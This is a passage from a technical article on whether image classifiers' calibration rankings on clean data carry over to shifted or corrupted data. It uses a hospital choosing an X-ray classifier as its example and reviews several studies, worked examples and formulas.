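The researchers are less clear about how close it comes to chance. At one point they write that in-distribution calibration does not predict calibration on shifted data. Elsewhere they say that all the in-distribution measures transfer moderately well, though ECE is the worst of them. The second description fits a coefficient that is low but above zero. With such a coefficient, the hospital would still do a little better choosing by clean ECE than choosing at random.

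The researchers applied 17 kinds of corruption, at five severities, to each in-distribution test set and measured every network's ECE again. ECE on these corrupted images predicted ECE on the naturally shifted data significantly better than ECE on the clean images did.

This was true only of calibration. Classification error on the corrupted images predicted shifted error slightly less well than error on the clean images did, with an average rho of 0.44. The researchers also fitted a straight line predicting shifted error from clean error, then correlated the line's residuals with error on the corrupted images. The correlation was 0.01, so the corrupted images added practically nothing to what clean error already predicted.

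The difference may arise because a network makes few mistakes on clean images, so its clean ECE depends mostly on how confident it is when it's right. Corruption causes more mistakes and shows whether confidence falls with accuracy, which calibration requires on any shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues don't test this explanation.

For ECE and every other measure, the best predictor of a network's result on shifted data was its result on other shifted data. For example, for a network fine-tuned on DomainNet's photographs, the predictor of ECE on sketches was its average ECE on the four remaining styles: clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings. For the hospital, this would mean ranking the five classifiers on labelled scans from several other hospitals.

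Two features of the comparison favour this predictor. Where a task has more than three datasets, the predictor is an average over several of them (two in PACS, eight in SVIRO), which makes it less noisy than a single measurement. It also can't be computed for the four WILDS tasks, which have only one shifted test set each, so its result is based on six tasks rather than ten. Neither point makes the result implausible, but the size of the advantage could differ for someone with scans from only one other hospital.

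### Whether calibration follows accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues found that networks with lower error on familiar data also tended to have lower ECE on it. If the most accurate networks were always the best calibrated, the hospital could choose the most accurate classifier and ignore ECE. But the link did not extend to shifted data, and a network's calibration on familiar images did not predict its accuracy on shifted ones.

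They also looked for a common cause behind the measures with factor analysis, a statistical method that tries to explain many columns of a table with a few hidden quantities, called factors. Each row of their table was a fine-tuned network, and each of the 16 columns was a measure on familiar, corrupted or shifted data. The method approximates each column as a weighted sum of the factors:

$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik} f_k$$

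Here $c_i$ is a column, such as ECE on corrupted images, and $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the factors. The weights $\lambda$, called loadings, lie between −1 and 1 and show how closely a column follows each factor. Two columns that depend on the same factor tend to rise and fall together.

The researchers kept four factors, using a common rule of thumb for how much variation a factor must explain. The first was closely tied to classification error, log-likelihood and adversarial error. The second appeared only in measurements on shifted data. The third mainly reflected ECE, and the fourth mainly reflected demographic disparity. In this study, demographic disparity measures how differently a network treats two groups of images chosen by an algorithm. Because ECE had its own factor, the researchers concluded that it is largely independent of classification error.

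The factor analysis can't settle whether a network's ECE on different kinds of data has something in common, although a separate factor for calibration could look like evidence that it does, and so support the opposite view. The analysis pools networks from all the training datasets, which the correlation matrix was designed to avoid. If ECE is high on every kind of data in one task and low in another, this alone could produce a calibration factor, even if the networks were ordered randomly within each task.

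An overall figure can hide opposite results on individual tasks. Networks that were better calibrated on familiar images were more accurate on shifted images in Terra Incognita, a wildlife camera dataset, but less accurate in FMoW, the WILDS satellite dataset. Both relationships were strong, so a study of only one dataset would give the opposite advice from a study of the other about choosing a well-calibrated network for its accuracy elsewhere.

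The FMoW result comes from a single pair of datasets. On Terra Incognita, shifted accuracy either stayed very low regardless of accuracy on familiar data or varied almost at random. The nine architectures misclassified between 64% and 74% of shifted images on average. The relationship that differed between the two tasks was also between calibration and accuracy, so the results don't show that the ECE ranking itself held in one task and reversed in the other. They do make it risky to assume that a relationship found in one field applies to X-rays.

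### The limits of a single average

An average over ten such different tasks can hide both good and bad transfer. In the WILDS microscopy task, most networks failed even on familiar data, with average error ranging from 87.5% for Swin Transformer to 98.3% for MLP-Mixer. A calibration ranking of classifiers that are nearly always wrong matters little in practice, but this pair of datasets makes up a tenth of the average.

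At the other extreme, average error on familiar images in SVIRO was between 1.4% and 4.7%, and networks with almost the same accuracy on those images had quite different accuracy in other cars. When errors are this rare, ECE values on familiar images are probably close together too, and measurement noise can decide their order. Low transfer would then mean that the test on familiar images was too easy to separate the networks. A harder test from the same source might separate them better.

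The accuracy results vary just as much. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy under shift closely follows in-distribution accuracy, but Wenzel and colleagues saw a clear relationship only in some tasks, such as DomainNet and Office-Home. Calibration may therefore transfer poorly partly because the results include tasks where hardly any measure transfers. ECE came last among the measures, which is better evidence of a problem specific to calibration than its low coefficient.

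The averaged rho also depends on which networks are ranked. Each full dataset has 216 networks (nine architectures in 24 versions), which make 23,220 pairs. Only 864 of those pairs, fewer than 4%, compare two architectures with identical training settings. The others differ in learning rate, length of training or another setting, and some share an architecture. The averaged rho therefore mostly describes how well clean ECE ranks a mixture of architectures and training choices. A buyer comparing five products that their developers have already tuned has a different and perhaps easier problem.

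Wenzel and colleagues don't describe any temperature scaling, so they apparently ranked networks by the calibration of their raw confidences. Minderer and colleagues mainly defend the ranking after scaling. Since scaling changes the order of models even on clean data, both groups could be right about their own rankings.

All nine starting networks date from 2022 or earlier and had been trained on ImageNet or the larger collection it comes from, and each architecture appears in only one size. The study therefore can't show whether a larger version of a network is better calibrated under shift after fine-tuning, or whether newer training data would change the result. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and Mitliagkas, 2023) used 100 models to examine how network size, the amount of pretraining data and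 the training strategy affect calibration after fine-tuning.

Wenzel and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. This relationship did not hold on the other tasks after fine-tuning, and robustness on the ImageNet shifts added little to what ordinary ImageNet accuracy already predicted. They did not measure calibration, but the same may be true of it. If so, the stable calibration ranking that Minderer and colleagues saw on ImageNet and its variants may be partly a feature of those datasets, and a hospital with a fine-tuned classifier would have less reason to rely on it.

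## The case for ranking models on shifted data instead

If the ranking on clean data isn't a safe guide, the obvious alternative is to rank models on shifted data. A hospital that hasn't labelled its own scans would have to use other shifted data, so this works only if rankings agree across different shifts. The main evidence that they do comes from tests by Lehmann and colleagues on satellite and aerial images.

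### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

The researchers tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers summarising its content. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters and no pretraining. The researchers kept every encoder fixed and trained only a linear probe, a single layer that converts the encoder's numbers into class probabilities. Because they used the same type of probe each time, they attribute differences in calibration to the encoders.

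They trained the probes on clean images from four classification datasets, then tested them on corrupted images. The simulated cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and all of them at severity 5. The motion blur smeared each image across 3 pixels at severity 1 and 21 at severity 5, and the sensor noise also grew with severity. The rankings use each encoder's average over the four datasets, before any temperature scaling:

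| Ranking | Compared with | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ECE | ECE under cloud, severity 3 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Clean ECE | ECE under cloud, severity 5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Clean accuracy | ECE under cloud, severity 3 | 0.27 | 64% |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy under cloud, severity 3 | 0.39 | 70% |
| ECE under cloud, severity 3 | ECE under cloud, severity 5 | 0.72 | 86% |

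Sixteen encoders make 120 pairs. About 64 pairs have the same order by clean ECE as by ECE under moderate cloud, compared with 60 expected by chance. About 103 pairs keep their order from severity 3 to severity 5.

Clean accuracy appears to predict calibration under cloud better than clean calibration does (tau of 0.27 against 0.07), but 16 encoders are too few to establish this. Two unrelated rankings of 16 encoders have a tau between −0.36 and 0.36 about 95% of the time. Accuracy rankings weren't always stable either. Under sensor noise, the tau between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5.

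Lehmann and colleagues also tested 15 of the encoders on five segmentation datasets, where a model labels every pixel instead of the whole image. Under sensor noise, the tau between the clean and shifted ECE rankings fell from about 0.57 at severity 1 to about 0.05 by severity 3, so the clean ranking was still somewhat useful under mild noise. The ranking by segmentation accuracy became almost as unreliable.

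### A worked example with five encoders

Five of the 16 encoders are enough to show how the clean ranking can fail while the shifted rankings agree:

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Clean ECE | ECE, cloud severity 3 | ECE, cloud severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | photographs | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Clay | satellite and aerial | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | photographs | 0.030 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
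| Prithvi | satellite and aerial | 0.062 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Swin-Tiny | photographs | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The table lists them from best to worst on clean images. At severity 3, Swin-Tiny moves from last place to first, which reverses its order with each of the other four. ResNet-50 also overtakes Clay. Five of the ten pairs have switched, so

$$\tau_{\text{clean, severity 3}} = \frac{5 - 5}{10} = 0$$

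Between severity 3 and severity 5, only Clay and Prithvi change places:

$$\tau_{\text{severity 3, severity 5}} = \frac{9 - 1}{10} = 0.8$$

Both values are close to those for all 16 encoders. Tau also depends heavily on one unusual model, Swin-Tiny. Without it, five of the remaining six pairs in this example keep their order between clean images and severity 3, and tau rises from 0 to 0.67. Removing it from the full set raises tau from 0.07 to about 0.24.

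Choosing the best encoder on clean images would have worked better than the low tau suggests. ViT-L/16 had the lowest ECE of the 16 encoders on clean images. At severity 3, it ranked second under cloud, third under sensor noise and first under motion blur. Its ECE of 0.21 under cloud was much worse than Swin-Tiny's 0.09, but well below the average of 0.35. This is only one choice from one set of models, so it could easily be luck.

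### Why shifted rankings might agree

Rankings under different shifts would agree if encoders differ in how much their confidence falls on degraded images. A clean test set contains no degraded images, so it can't measure that difference.

Lehmann and colleagues found a difference of this kind between their two main groups of encoders. On clean images, mean ECE was 0.034 for the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and 0.038 for those trained on photographs. Under cloud of severity 3, it rose to 0.40 and 0.24, respectively. The satellite group had the higher mean ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

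To look for a cause, the researchers measured how much each encoder's output changed under corruption. They used centered kernel alignment, which compares how a set of images is arranged in the encoder's output before and after corruption. A value of 1 means the arrangement is the same. The satellite encoders' outputs changed less, with an average of about 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the photograph encoders. The satellite probes' confidence hardly depended on how much an image's output had changed. The probes' accuracy still fell, so they made many of their errors with high confidence.

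In all 15 conditions, ECE tended to rise more for encoders with more rigid outputs. The correlation was modest (median Spearman's rho of 0.39) and was statistically significant in six conditions. Panopticon, a satellite encoder, was a clear exception, with rigid output but the least overconfidence of all. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, so the study can't show that pretraining data or rigidity caused the overconfidence.

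### How much the encoder results can show

The gap between a tau of 0.07 and one of 0.72 is too large to attribute to the small number of encoders, but the exact value of the first is much less certain. Lehmann and colleagues rely on the decline in agreement with the clean ranking under all three corruptions, but these aren't independent tests, because they use the same encoders and images. The decline was also uneven. The ECE values in their table give a tau between clean images and severity 3 of about 0.29 for motion blur and about −0.03 for sensor noise.

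Half of the encoders also had a clean ECE between 0.020 and 0.030, whereas ECE under cloud of severity 3 ranged from 0.09 to 0.65. Three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so sampling noise could decide the clean order of many pairs, and part of the low tau may come from this imprecision. The cause matters less to a buyer, who can't use an imprecise ranking either way. Imprecision also can't explain the results for Swin-Tiny and Prithvi, which were clearly the worst calibrated on clean images but came first and second to last, respectively, under moderate cloud.

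A more serious problem is that the least confident model ranks best when nearly every answer is wrong. Suppose two models are each right 8% of the time, the mean accuracy under the strongest sensor noise. If their mean confidences are 0.65 and 0.98, and both are overconfident in every bin, their ECEs are 0.57 and 0.90. Mean accuracy was 15% under the heaviest cloud, so the rankings at severities 3 and 5 may agree partly because the models kept the same order of confidence.

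Ranking models on lightly clouded images avoids most of this problem and is still more useful than ranking them on clean images. In the published ECE values, the tau between the rankings at cloud severity 1 and severity 3 is about 0.6. Testing under even a mild shift may therefore reveal much of what a test on clean images misses.

The figures are also based on ECE before temperature scaling, whereas Minderer and colleagues mainly defend the clean ranking of scaled models. Scaling barely changed the average ECE under cloud of severity 3, which rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph group. Swin-Tiny's ECE rose by about 0.07 but was still the lowest. However, scaling could have changed the clean order, and the study gives no tau for scaled models, so it is unclear whether the clean ranking would have been a better guide after scaling.

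Calibration rankings in the study were unstable even without corrupted images. The researchers trained the probes on 1% to 75% of the available data. The tau between the rankings at 1% and 75% was 0.75 for accuracy but 0.28 for ECE. An encoder's place in a calibration ranking therefore depends on how much data the developer used to train the probe. A buyer who plans to retrain the last layer on a small local dataset should rank the models after retraining.

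All the corruptions were synthetic, and the encoders stayed fixed. The results may not apply to fully fine-tuned networks or to natural shifts, such as images from a new region or sensor.

### Whether one shift can stand in for another

The agreement between two severities of cloud is useful only to someone who already expects cloud. A hospital might have to use one kind of shift to predict calibration under another. The ECE values that Lehmann and colleagues published allow a rough test at severity 3:

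| Pair of rankings at severity 3 | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and sensor noise | 0.80 | 90% |
| Cloud and motion blur | 0.57 | 79% |
| Sensor noise and motion blur | 0.50 | 75% |

All these values are higher than the tau between clean images and any of the three corruptions. Near-total failure can't fully explain the agreement with motion blur, since mean accuracy under blur was still 0.66.

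Much of the agreement between the cloud and motion blur rankings, however, comes from the gap between the two groups of encoders. The tau between these rankings is about 0.7 among the eight satellite encoders but about −0.2 among the seven encoders trained on photographs. Swin-Tiny is the clearest example: it was the best calibrated encoder under cloud from severity 2 onwards but ranked near the middle under blur. The seven photograph encoders all had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.09 under blur, so their order there is uncertain. The cloud and sensor noise rankings agree much better, with a tau of about 0.8 in the photograph group and 0.7 in the satellite group.

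Testing on one corruption could therefore help a buyer avoid encoders that stay confident on any degraded image. It is less reliable for choosing between models that all handle corruption fairly well. Testing on several kinds of corruption would be safer, and it requires no new labels because the developer can corrupt clean images that are already labeled.

For natural shifts, the much larger study by Wenzel and colleagues also supports testing on shifted data. ECE on corrupted images was a better guide to calibration under these shifts than ECE on clean data, and ECE on other naturally shifted data was better still.

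### Severity tests of calibration methods

Papers that propose calibration methods often test them at every severity of a corruption benchmark. Several recent results suggest that the best method on clean data can remain the best on corrupted data.

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, propose a method called QaTS that gives each prediction its own temperature. The temperature depends on where the prediction's confidence ranks among the confidences on a clean calibration set:

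$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

Here $q(x)$ is the share of predictions on the calibration set with a confidence no higher than that of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that the researchers fit on the same set. A prediction with a low confidence rank gets a higher temperature, which lowers its confidence further.

They compared QaTS with five other methods and an uncorrected network on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version. All the methods used the same ViT-B/16 network, and the researchers fitted them only on clean images. The table gives ECE in per cent:

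| Method | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QaTS | 2.26 | 3.35 | 5.42 | 9.89 |
| FeatClip | 2.57 | 3.69 | 5.78 | 10.65 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.67 | 13.78 | 15.63 | 20.55 |
| AdaTS | 5.34 | 13.61 | 19.98 | 29.50 |
| Group calibration | 5.35 | 10.08 | 14.77 | 22.60 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.43 | 13.85 | 19.92 | 29.27 |
| No correction | 10.79 | 15.66 | 22.55 | 32.96 |

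QaTS has the lowest ECE on clean images and at all five severities, so choosing the method with the lowest clean ECE would also have given the lowest ECE under corruption. Only two of the 21 pairs switch order between clean images and severity 5, giving a tau of 0.81. Sharifdeen and colleagues, however, found almost no agreement between clean and shifted rankings on medical images, perhaps because images from other sources are a harder test than synthetic corruption.

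A smaller comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues supports ranking models on shifted data. They replaced the straight line in the formula for $T(x)$ with more flexible versions made of 2, 4 or 10 segments. On clean CIFAR-100, all four versions had an ECE between 2.24% and 2.26%, too close to justify preferring one. On strongly corrupted images, ECE was 9.89% for the straight line and rose steadily to 10.64% for the version with 10 segments.

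Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose EUA-Cal in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. This training method keeps a network's predictions close to those it made early in training, when it was better calibrated. With a ResNet-50, EUA-Cal had the lowest ECE of 13 methods on both clean CIFAR-10 and clean CIFAR-100. On the corrupted versions, Xie et al. claim only that it had a lower ECE than most of the other methods at every shift level. This is consistent with a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that EUA-Cal stayed first.

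In both papers, researchers tested their own method, which they had more reason to tune carefully than the other methods. Researchers are also more likely to publish a method that does well on both clean and corrupted images, so a new method's consistent lead is weak evidence about rankings in general. The order of the older methods is better evidence, and it is less stable. For example, group calibration had a much lower ECE than isotonic regression at severity 1 but a higher one at severities 4 and 5.

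Lehmann and colleagues found that replacing the linear probe with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible functions instead of fitting one, about tripled clean ECE (from 0.036 to 0.108) but cut ECE under heavy cloud by about half. A developer who looked only at clean ECE would have rejected the Gaussian process.

### Calibration in several hospitals at once

A developer with labelled data from several domains can check calibration in each one. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that a classifier calibrated in several domains is more likely to work in a new one.

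They give the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital, 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are. The features that produce the 0.9 evidently indicate different levels of risk in the two hospitals, so they may indicate yet another level in a third. If the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of these patients, 90% of the combined group is ill and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated at that score. A single ECE over pooled data can therefore hide miscalibration at each hospital, which a buyer needs to know about.

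Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified case. Some features, such as signs of infection on an X-ray, have the same relationship to the illness everywhere. Others are spurious, such as marks that technicians put on the image, and their relationship to the illness varies between hospitals. A linear classifier adds up the features with fixed weights to get a score $s$, which it converts into a probability. The features follow normal distributions, so in hospital $i$ the score does too. Call the difference between its mean for ill and for healthy patients $m_i$, its variance $v_i$ and the share of patients who are ill $\eta$. With the score centred midway between the two means, the true odds of illness are

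$$\log \frac{P(\text{ill} \mid s)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid s)} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{m_i}{v_i}\, s$$

The classifier gives the same probability for the same score in every hospital, so it can be right everywhere only if $m_i/v_i$ is the same everywhere. For example, suppose half of all patients are ill and the ratio is 2 in one hospital and 1 in another. A score of 1 then means an 88% chance of illness in the first hospital and 73% in the second.

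The stable features contribute the same amounts to $m_i$ and $v_i$ in every hospital, while the contributions of the spurious features vary. If there are more than twice as many training hospitals as spurious features, and the hospitals differ enough, the ratio between $m_i$ and $v_i$ can stay constant only if the classifier gives the spurious features no weight. Such a classifier is also calibrated in any new hospital of the same kind.

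The result depends on strong assumptions. A real image network isn't linear and may use very many spurious features, so a developer would rarely have enough hospitals. The illness must also be equally common everywhere. If it isn't, $\eta$ changes, and even a classifier that ignores every spurious feature will be miscalibrated. Wald and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their methods, not a full justification.

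They suggest setting a minimum accuracy and then choosing the model with the lowest ECE averaged over the training domains. They tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour helps predict the label during training but misleads the model in the final test. Across 300 models, the correlation between average ECE on the training domains and accuracy in the new domain was −0.92, so better calibrated models tended to be more accurate there.

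They also penalised miscalibration in each domain during training. On tissue slides from a hospital that the model had not seen, this raised the accuracy of a standard network from 66.7% to 75.8%. These experiments measured accuracy in the new domain, not calibration, so they don't directly show that a calibration ranking based on several hospitals would hold at another. They suggest that calibration measured separately in several places contains useful information that a single in-distribution figure lacks.

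### Estimating calibration without labels

A hospital without labels usually still has plenty of its own scans. It can run each classifier on them and calculate mean confidence, so it would need only an estimate of accuracy to work out the signed calibration gap.

Average thresholded confidence, one of many methods for estimating accuracy without labels, uses a confidence threshold chosen on labelled clean data. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean scans, the threshold is the confidence that 90% of its clean predictions exceed. If 75% of its predictions on the hospital's scans exceed that threshold, its estimated accuracy there is 75%. If its mean confidence on those scans is 0.85, the estimated gap between confidence and accuracy is +0.10.

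*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Ranking models by calibration would probably be harder still, because an error of five percentage points in a model's estimated accuracy changes its estimated gap by 0.05, which is often more than the difference between two competing models.

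Some methods also assume the answer to the hospital's question. One of the ten, difference of confidences, compares a model's mean confidence on clean and shifted data. If the hospital treats the fall in confidence as the fall in accuracy, the estimated gap on its own scans will always equal the gap on clean data. For example, a model with 0.90 confidence and 0.87 accuracy on clean scans has a gap of +0.03. If its confidence falls to 0.80 on the hospital's scans, its estimated accuracy is 0.77 and its estimated gap is still +0.03. Since this holds for every model, ranking by estimated gap gives the same order as the clean ranking.

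## Why over- and underconfidence make the order change

If a hospital knows only that one X-ray classifier has an ECE of 0.01 on clean scans and another has 0.06, it can't tell which will be better calibrated on its own scans. It would also need to know whether each classifier is overconfident or underconfident, and how quickly its confidence falls as its accuracy falls. These differences can explain much of the disagreement between studies of calibration rankings.

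### How a shift moves the signed gap

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a shift that lowers both changes it by

$$g_{\text{shifted}} - g_{\text{clean}} = (\text{fall in accuracy}) - (\text{fall in confidence})$$

For example, if accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and mean confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.78, the gap (confidence minus accuracy) rises by 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, from +0.02 to +0.08.

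The gap also sets a minimum for ECE. It is the weighted average of the differences between confidence and accuracy in the bins, with their signs kept, while ECE averages the same differences without their signs:

$$|g| = \Bigl|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

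The two sides are equal when the model errs in the same direction in every bin.

### Two ways for models to change places

Suppose that each step of corruption severity lowers the accuracy of models A and B by 0.06 and their confidence by 0.03, so both gaps rise by 0.03 per step. A starts slightly overconfident, at +0.01, and B starts underconfident, at −0.06. Model C starts at +0.03, but its confidence follows its accuracy more closely, and its gap rises by only 0.01 per step. If each model errs in one direction throughout, its ECE is the size of its gap:

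| Severity | Gap of A | Gap of B | Gap of C | Order by ECE, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.03 | A, C, B |
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 | B, then A and C level |
| 2 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.05 | B, C, A |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.06 | B, C, A |
| 4 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.07 | B, C, A |
| 5 | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.08 | C, B, A |

A and B switch order because A starts overconfident and B starts underconfident. Their ECEs are equal when 0.01 + 0.03*s* = 0.06 − 0.03*s*, at a severity *s* of 0.83. If both had started overconfident, their ECEs would have risen at the same rate, and their order would have stayed the same at every severity.

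A and C are both overconfident from the start, but A's gap grows faster, so their order reverses. They are equal at severity 1, and C is better calibrated after that. C also overtakes B between severities 4 and 5, once B is no longer underconfident.

By severity 3, the clean order has reversed. A hospital that had seen whether each model was over- or underconfident, as well as its ECE, would have known that B could tolerate some shift before becoming overconfident. But it still would not have known about C's slower rise, which doesn't show up on clean data.

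### A simple model of starting gaps and rates

The same idea extends to a large set of models. The calculation below is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Let each model *i* have a starting gap $a_i$ and a rate $b_i$ at which the gap rises with severity *s*:

$$g_i(s) = a_i + b_i s$$

If the starting gaps and the rates are independent across models, the correlation between the clean gap and the gap at severity *s* is

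$$\text{corr}\bigl(g(0), g(s)\bigr) = \frac{\text{sd}(a)}{\sqrt{\text{sd}(a)^2 + s^2\,\text{sd}(b)^2}}$$

where sd is the standard deviation across models. The clean gap contains only the starting point. As severity grows, differences in rate make up more and more of the shifted gap, and the correlation falls.

The correlations below are for standard deviations of 0.01 in the starting gaps and 0.02 in the rates. The last column gives the equivalent Kendall's tau if gaps are normally distributed.

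| Gaps compared | Correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and severity 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Clean and severity 3 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Severity 1 and severity 3 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Severity 3 and severity 5 | almost 1 | 0.96 |

This resembles the pattern that Lehmann and colleagues found under cloud, where tau was 0.07 between clean images and severity 3 but 0.72 between severities 3 and 5. Differing rates alone can therefore produce such a pattern, but the resemblance isn't evidence for the model, because the two standard deviations are made up.

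The model can fail in several ways. For example, the clean order holds much better if the models differ a lot in their starting gaps and little in their rates. With a standard deviation of 0.06 for the starting gaps and 0.01 for the rates, the correlation between clean data and severity 3 is 0.89.

Starting gaps and rates may also be correlated. Suppose the standard deviations are again 0.01 and 0.02, but the correlation between starting gap and rate is 0.5. The starting gap then has a correlation of 0.61 with the gap at severity 3. If the correlation between starting gap and rate is −0.5 instead, the correlation between the two gaps is −0.36, so the order tends to reverse. Both positive and negative correlations between starting gap and rate appear to occur in the results of Minderer and colleagues. ViT and MLP-Mixer were the best calibrated families on clean images and also lost calibration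 more slowly. Within a family, larger models tended to start slightly worse but lose calibration more slowly.

The formula also describes the signed gap, which gives the same order as ECE only when all the models are overconfident in every bin. If some start underconfident, as B does, the ECE order can change even when every model has the same rate. The gap also can't keep rising in a straight line, because accuracy stops falling once a model is guessing, and any further fall in confidence then narrows the gap. A model's rate can also differ between blur and cloud, so the rankings under the two shifts agree only to the extent that the models' rates do.

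### Image models that start underconfident

Hekler and colleagues found Model B's behaviour in all three of the newer image networks they tested: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On clean ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.77.

On corrupted images, the newer networks became less accurate, but their ECE fell as severity rose. The ECE of the three older networks rose with each increase in severity. These trends are averages over 19 kinds of corruption, so individual corruptions may differ. The researchers give the same explanation for the fall in ECE as in the model B example.

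Besides starting from different points, the two groups moved towards overconfidence at different rates. The newer networks moved only slightly, and ConvNeXt was still underconfident under severe shift, while the older networks moved much further. Both differences favour the newer networks under shift, but only the starting point affects their ECE on clean data, which it raises.

It is unclear why the newer networks start out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list several possible causes, including the networks' design, the scale and variety of their pretraining data, and training methods such as data augmentation, but did not separate their effects. The amount of pretraining data can't be the whole explanation, because the older ViT was also pretrained on the larger collection that ImageNet comes from. The study had only three networks in each group, so the division between old and new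 may not apply to other models.

After retraining on skin photographs, ConvNeXt and BEiT no longer became better calibrated under corruption, so retraining can apparently change whether a model starts out underconfident. The four medical datasets were much smaller than ImageNet or had far fewer classes: 780 breast ultrasounds, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. The researchers tested a shift only on the skin photographs, using general corruptions such as noise and blur, and marks found in clinical images, such as black corners. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a ConvNeXt-based X-ray classifier is underconfident because ConvNeXt is on ImageNet. It would have to ask the developer for the retrained classifier's signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

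### When correcting clean calibration does harm under shift

An underconfident model's clean ECE is easy to improve, but the correction removes the margin that protects it under shift. Suppose a model has a clean gap of −*u*, and temperature scaling raises its confidence until the gap is about zero. A shift then raises the gap by *r* in both versions. The scaled version has an ECE of about *r*, and the unscaled version has one of about |*r* − *u*|. The unscaled version is therefore better calibrated as soon as

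$$r > \frac{u}{2}$$

For model B, *u* is 0.06 and *r* is 0.03 per step, so scaling helps below severity 1 and hurts above it. For an overconfident model, scaling lowers confidence, which helps on clean data and keeps helping as the gap grows.

Hekler and colleagues tested four methods for this kind of correction, all fitted on 10% of the ImageNet validation images. The first was temperature scaling. The second, ensemble temperature scaling, mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for every class. The other two, isotonic regression and splines, map confidence to accuracy with a more flexible curve.

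All four methods improved the newer networks' calibration on clean images and under mild corruption. At severities 4 and 5, all four methods made EVA's calibration worse. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. EVA's calibration also got worse after correction on ImageNetV2. ConvNeXt's calibration improved on ImageNetV2 but got worse on ImageNet-A, while that of the older ResNet and ViT improved on both.

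The rule above fits ConvNeXt's result on ImageNetV2. ConvNeXt's clean ECE was 0.094, so scaling should help until the shift raises the gap by about 0.047. The newer networks' ECE fell by at most 0.037 on ImageNetV2, which suggests the gap rose by less than that. The rule fits ImageNet-A less well. ConvNeXt's ECE before scaling hardly changed there and the network was still underconfident, so its gap can't have risen much and scaling should have helped.

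A likely reason is that temperature scaling changes some confidences more than others. With two classes, a temperature of 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.95 by about 0.05 and one of 0.73 by 0.15. Hard images such as those in ImageNet-A produce more middling confidences, so a temperature fitted on clean images can raise confidence on them too much.

The order of the correction methods changed too. On clean ImageNet, isotonic regression and splines gave lower ECE than the two temperature methods for every network. The difference shrank as the shift grew, and for ViT at severity 5 the temperature methods were better. The flexible curves of isotonic regression and splines probably fit details of the clean data that no longer apply under strong corruption.

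Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling when calibration matters. That is good advice for mild shifts, but their ImageNet-A result suggests that the unscaled model might be better for severe ones.

Temperature scaling generally changes the gap between a model's confidence and accuracy on in-distribution data much more than it changes how quickly that gap grows under shift. This helps explain why temperature scaling fell behind ensembles under shift in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, since an ensemble's confidence falls more on unfamiliar images.

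### Trading calibration on familiar data for calibration under shift

A developer can also make a model underconfident on purpose. Its clean calibration gets worse, but it has more room before it becomes overconfident. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found such a trade-off on five of eight datasets. They trained 420 models and used only natural shifts:

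| Dataset | Images | What changes | Trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | animals | subtypes within each class | yes |
| Entity30 | objects and animals | subtypes within each class | yes |
| CameLyon | tissue slides | staining, hospital | yes |
| CXR | chest X-rays | scanner, patients, share who are ill | yes |
| RETINA | photographs of the retina | equipment, patients, share who are ill | yes |
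| EMBED | mammograms | scanner | no clear one |
| iCam | wildlife camera pictures | location, mix of species | no clear one |
| DomainNet | objects in several styles | style, mix of classes | no clear one |

The chest X-ray test resembles the hospital's situation. The researchers trained classifiers on one public collection of X-rays and tested them on 25,000 images from another.

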